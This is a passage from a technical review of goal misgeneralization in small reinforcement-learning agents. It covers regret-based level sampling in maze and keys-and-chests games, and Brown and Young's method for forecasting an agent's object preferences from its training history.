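| cheese on a dish | cheese and dish on the same square | cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

CoinRun needed at most 2 percent distinguishing levels, so their share alone does not predict which goal an agent will learn. How the agent sees the alternatives also matters. The dish game represents the agent's view as a stack of yes-or-no grids. In the main experiments, six grids mark the dish and one marks the cheese, which makes the dish easier to learn. When the researchers marked the dish in just one grid, ordinary training was fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. Adding dish grids made agents much more likely to learn to seek the dish, although the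 reward and the mix of levels stayed the same.

Longer training helped a little. When distinguishing levels made up 0.1 percent of the training mix in the dish game, ordinary training gradually stopped producing agents that seek the dish after 200 million steps. With smaller shares of these levels, even 1,500 million steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

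Those methods approximate the adversary with a collection of 4,096 levels. *Prioritized level replay* samples levels from the ordinary mix, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest estimates for further training. *ACCEL* also makes small random edits to the levels it replays, so it can produce many variants of a rare useful level. In the main experiments, the edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

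In the corner game, all the regret-based methods worked with 1 percent distinguishing levels, a tenth of what ordinary training needed. The strongest combination, ACCEL with an exact calculation of the best possible return, worked in all three games at every share above zero. With no distinguishing levels, the methods had nothing to amplify. ACCEL still succeeded when its edits could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, which allowed the adversary to create distinguishing levels.

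Researchers can rarely calculate the best possible return exactly outside such small games, so in practice they estimate it with the highest return the agent has achieved in a level. In keys and chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so an agent rarely does well there by luck. The estimate therefore stays too low, and the adversary overlooks the levels where the agent has most to learn.

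The keys game also gives some evidence about why agents collect surplus keys. In the version by Langosco and colleagues, an agent could mistake the keys displayed in its inventory for keys to collect. In this version the inventory has its own grid, which makes that mistake much less likely. The agents that earned little reward still tended to carry more keys, in levels where three were enough. Agents trained only on levels with 10 keys and 3 chests did worse when keys were scarce, so what they had learned about opening chests did not fully carry over to those levels.

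For the corner game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues broke down the results by the cheese's position. They took one agent from each training setup and placed the cheese on each of 122 squares, keeping the walls and the starting square fixed. With a larger share of distinguishing levels or a stronger method, the agent generally reached the cheese on more of the squares, though some agents had blind spots. Each agent's success therefore depended on where the cheese was, which is evidence against a complete switch from "corner" to "cheese". But as with the maze statistics, an agent that pursues only cheese and sometimes fails to detect it would produce similar results. An agent that never reached the cheese also had only about four attempts per square.

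The researchers tested each agent on ordinary levels and on only one kind of shift: moving the cheese, separating it from the dish, or reversing the ratio of keys to chests. They did not test, for example, whether a mouse that had learned to find cheese anywhere would still do so with a dish in the maze.

### Forecasting preferences from training history

Brown and Young try to predict an agent's preferences from its training alone. Their 298 agents, whose choices between pairs of objects were very consistent, had many different training histories. In each training stage, an agent spent 3 million steps learning to reach one object, such as a red cross, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and −0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents had a single stage, 96 had a second stage with the same target or a different one, and 190 had an unrewarded distractor object in some of their mazes.

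Agents kept some preferences from earlier training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, in addition to crosses. When the two targets shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on a red cross. Reversing the order of the targets could change the outcome considerably when they shared a feature, but made little difference when they had nothing in common.

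Brown and Young's forecasting method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, one for each color and shape. An object's value is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the logistic formula turns it into the probability that the modeled agent reaches a lone object. The method then simulates training by updating the ten numbers. Each stage raises the value of the rewarded object until it settles at 1/τ, where τ is a constant that reflects how imperfectly agents pursue their targets. The fitted τ is 0.698, so the value settles at about 1.43, which corresponds to reaching the target 81 percent of the time.

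A simplified calculation shows how this reproduces the experimental findings. Assume that all features are equally easy to learn and start at zero. Each stage then divides whatever value is still missing equally between the target's color and its shape:

| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red cross | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |
| red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
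| red cross, then red diamond | 1.07 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| blue diamond, then red cross | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

After training on the red diamond, a red cross has a value of 0.72 because it is red. That leaves only 0.72, half of which goes to the cross shape. Reversing the training order swaps the values of the two shapes. In the last row, the objects share no features, so the order doesn't matter.

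The calculation also suggests that naming a goal after one test can mislead. In the second row, a red diamond is worth 1.79 and a red cross 1.43, so the agent should choose its old target, the diamond, over its latest one about 59 percent of the time. An observer who had only seen it head for red crosses would not expect this. The 59 percent figure comes from the simplified arithmetic and was not measured.

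The full method no longer assumes that all features are equal. It estimates how easily each feature is learned and how far training on one feature spills over to others, using 57 constants shared by all 298 agents. By these estimates, crosses are by far the easiest feature to learn.

Brown and Young tested the forecasts in three ways. They held out a quarter of the training histories at a time and used agents with the other histories to predict the held-out agents. They also used single-stage agents to predict two-stage ones, and agents trained without distractors to predict agents trained with them. The table gives the loss, the same error measure as before.

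| What the forecast takes into account | Held-out histories | Two-stage agents | Agents with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| all stages, in order | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| all stages, order ignored | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| last stage only | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| nothing (random guessing) | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

Forecasts based only on the last training stage are clearly worse, so the goal an agent was most recently rewarded for doesn't fully predict its preferences. Accounting for the order of the stages improves the forecasts only slightly, even though order has a clear effect in some pairs of stages. The method is also useful for unfamiliar kinds of training. When fitted only to single-stage agents, it roughly halves the loss for two-stage agents.

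### Training history compared with observation

Scores fitted to each agent's own choices had a loss of 0.092. The forecasts for held-out histories achieved about 78 percent of those scores' improvement over guessing, without anyone observing the agents.

With enough episodes, observing an agent still predicts its preferences better than forecasting them from its training. Brown and Young report that their forecasting method picks the object an agent prefers in 87.7 percent of clear cases, but this drops to 79.0 percent when they leave out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. The nearest equivalent for scores based on observation is the 89.73 percent mentioned earlier. This comparison favors the forecasts, because they were scored on agents the method was fitted to, while the observation-based scores were tested on held-out pairs. However, the observation-based scores required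 about 20,000 episodes of observation per agent.

Neither figure answers the question for a goal inferred from a single test. Brown and Young have released their data, so someone could infer a goal from each agent's choice between one pair of objects, then compare how well that goal and the agent's training history predict its choices for the other 275 pairs. In the simplified calculation, training history should predict the choices better whenever the agent's earlier targets share features with the objects in the pair, because a single pair cannot reveal all the values involved.

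Part of the remaining error may be impossible to remove. Brown and Young trained only one agent per history, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that retraining with a new seed produced agents with markedly different preferences. A forecast based on training history cannot account for differences that depend on the seed. Training several agents per history would show how much of the error comes from the seed and how much from faults in the method.

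Another limit is that all the agents share one network design and one training algorithm. Nobody knows whether the method would work for longer sequences of training or for goals that don't divide neatly into features. The method also has no term for a wall, a corner or a direction, so it could not have predicted that a CoinRun agent would walk through the end wall.
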